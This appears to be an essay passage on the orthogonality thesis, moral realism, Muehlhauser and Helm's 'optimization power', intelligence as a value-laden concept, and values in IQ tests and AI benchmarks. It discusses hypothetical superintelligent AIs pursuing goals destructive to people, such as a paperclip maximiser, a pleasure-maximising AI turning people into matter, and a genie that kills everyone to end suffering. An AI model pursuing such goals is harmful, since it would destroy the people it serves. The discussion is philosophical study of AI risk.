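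Häggström points out that moral realism alone wouldn't change what a paperclip maximiser does. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and discovering it would have to make the agent act on it. He calls these three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each claim. He is sceptical of the combination but gives it some probability, so he thinks the possibility reduces the risk from AI without eliminating it.

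The last condition may be the hardest to meet. David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire, so someone could know a donation would save a life and have no inclination to give. Kant held that better reasoning brings both better moral insight and more motivation to follow it. Bostrom's thesis doesn't require Hume to be right. Even if moral beliefs motivate, an agent might have another desire that always outweighs them, or it might be extremely intelligent and never form moral beliefs.

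Some people argue from experience that intelligence and good values go together. Dung (2024) describes and rejects this argument in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. They reason that, other things being equal, a smarter person should be better at learning and reasoning, including about morality. As Dung reports, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes that very few of the 20th century's great scientists came to support Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Dung thinks such arguments misconstrue the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. The scientists were all human, with human emotions and upbringings, so a pattern among them is weak evidence about an agent that has neither.

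*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also rejects the orthogonality thesis, but for a different reason. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that more intelligence brings better values, since a wasp that lays its eggs in living caterpillars has also learned what it needs.

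Moral realism could also be true without being reassuring. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes AIs that use reason to discover the correct moral theory. If the theory is like Kant's, they would have a duty not to lie to us or kill us, but they might not care whether we flourish. If it requires maximising pleasure, the result could be worse. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's later book in which an AI with this aim would have reason to turn all matter, including people, into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested making an exception of the Milky Way and setting it aside for us.

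There are also possibilities between "any goal" and "only the right goal". Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with picturing an agent's goal as a point that moves as the agent reflects. Under the orthogonality thesis the point could settle almost anywhere, and under the Tall Order it could settle in only one place. It might instead settle in one of a few places, depending on where it started, and some of these might be much better for people than others. Reflection would then rule out many goals but leave more than one.

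Defining intelligence can't settle any of this. Suppose moral realists are right, and a fully rational agent would grasp the moral truth and act on it. Bostrom replies that an agent might lack the faculty this requires and still plan impeccably. A realist could refuse to call that agent intelligent, but its plans would be just as effective, and people trying to predict its behavior would need another word for its ability. Bostrom's definition also isn't evidence against moral truths, or against the view that a good enough planner would come to care about them.

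### Optimization without intelligence

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, avoid the argument over the word "intelligence" by using a different term. They cite research in which ordinary people associate intelligence with being careful and socially competent, and with not being dishonest. People like intelligence, so they assume that intelligent agents have other good traits. These associations vary between cultures, and Chinese people tend to include modesty and perseverance. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines might be more moral than we are, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm object that this correlation may depend on human brains and human societies, which machines don't share.

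"Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" uses the term "optimization power" instead of "intelligence", and defines it as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. It calls a machine with vastly more of this ability than any person a "machine superoptimizer". Few people would expect a machine with that name to be modest, or to choose to stop making paperclips because it had made enough.

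The new term removes a misleading association but doesn't provide a way to measure optimization power. Muehlhauser and Helm think of optimization power as expected performance across a broad class of goals, so someone must still decide how much each goal counts. The score in bits that Yudkowsky proposed has its own difficulties. Muehlhauser and Helm regard Legg's formula as only a preliminary step, because it covers rewards rather than goals about the state of the world and ignores the physical limits on an agent's computing. Müller and Cannon could still ask whether a superoptimizer that understood the world well enough to be dangerous would also reconsider its goals, and calling it a superoptimizer is no evidence that it wouldn't.

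It also leaves out the choice of ends, which takes up most of the rest of Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years and enforce throughout the universe whatever moral principles you give it. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it finds a painless way to kill everyone. The genie is equally powerful in both cases, so a measure of its power wouldn't help you choose the principles. Choosing them well would take a lot of thought, and most people would call that thought intelligent.

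### A word that describes and praises

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes something and evaluates it. In *Making Intelligence* (2022), Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give the example of "open-minded", which describes how somebody tends to respond to evidence and also praises them for it. They hold that "intelligent" works in the same way. If so, that would help explain why people hesitate to use the word for a machine that turns everyone into paperclips.

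In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) traces what people have used the concept for. Aristotle argued that those with superior reason should rule, and that some people were slaves by nature because they lacked it. European colonisers later used similar claims to justify taking other people's land. Francis Galton, who coined the term "eugenics", thought the poor were poor because they were mentally inferior and wanted to discourage them from having children. Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find children who needed special teaching, but American psychologists turned it into a way of ranking everybody. One of them, Carl Brigham, used test results from 1.75 million army recruits to argue that "Nordic" people were the most intelligent. His work contributed to stricter immigration laws, and he later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

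Galton and Brigham were accomplished scholars, which counts somewhat against Aaronson's suggestion that intellectual ability protects people from bad values. But this history doesn't show that intelligence tests measure nothing. Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence, and he says that some people's misuse of it doesn't discredit the whole field. Brigham drew the wrong conclusions from the scores, and someone who shared all his prejudices could have discovered the mistake.

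Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that values shape intelligence tests. Researchers must decide which abilities count as intelligence, and cultures disagree about that. Some psychologists try to avoid the problem by studying only Spearman's general factor. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that this covers only the most general level of ability, and that researchers still disagree about how many narrower domains there are and what to call them. Researchers also defend IQ tests by showing that the scores predict health, education and success at work, and they pick those outcomes because people care about them.

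AI benchmarks involve similar choices. SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, averages a model's scores on eight tasks into a single number meant to track general progress. HELM, a later benchmark, uses tasks chosen for their importance to society, including the detection of toxic text, and its paper describes these choices as contestable. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that nobody can build a leaderboard without relying on values.

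That is a claim about choosing a measure, which is easy to confuse with a claim about the result. A basketball coach measures players' height because he wants to win games, but his aim doesn't affect how tall they are. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether SuperGLUE's eight tasks matter will get the same average if they run the same model under the same conditions. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that even if there are value-neutral facts, deciding which are worth finding out depends on values.

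In some tests, though, values do affect the result. A benchmark for toxic language needs people to label examples as toxic or harmless, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask whether the labels should reflect one culture or several. Suppose labellers in two countries agree on 80 of 100 comments, but those in the first country consider the other 20 offensive and those in the second consider them friendly teasing. A model that agrees with the first group on every comment scores 100 by that group's labels and 80 by the second group's. Each score measures agreement with one group, but calling either one the model's ability to detect toxicity assumes that group's judgment is the right one.

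A test can also change what it measures. If teachers wrongly believe that some pupils have little potential, those pupils may lose interest and score badly later, which seems to confirm the belief. The later score accurately records how the pupils did that day, but it is poor evidence of what they could have learned with better teaching.

Values also affect how much evidence is enough, as they do for doctors who weigh missed cases against false alarms. A school that thinks missing a struggling child is the worse mistake should give extra help to a pupil who scores slightly too high to qualify, while a school with only a few places might reasonably wait for a second test before helping a pupil with the same score.
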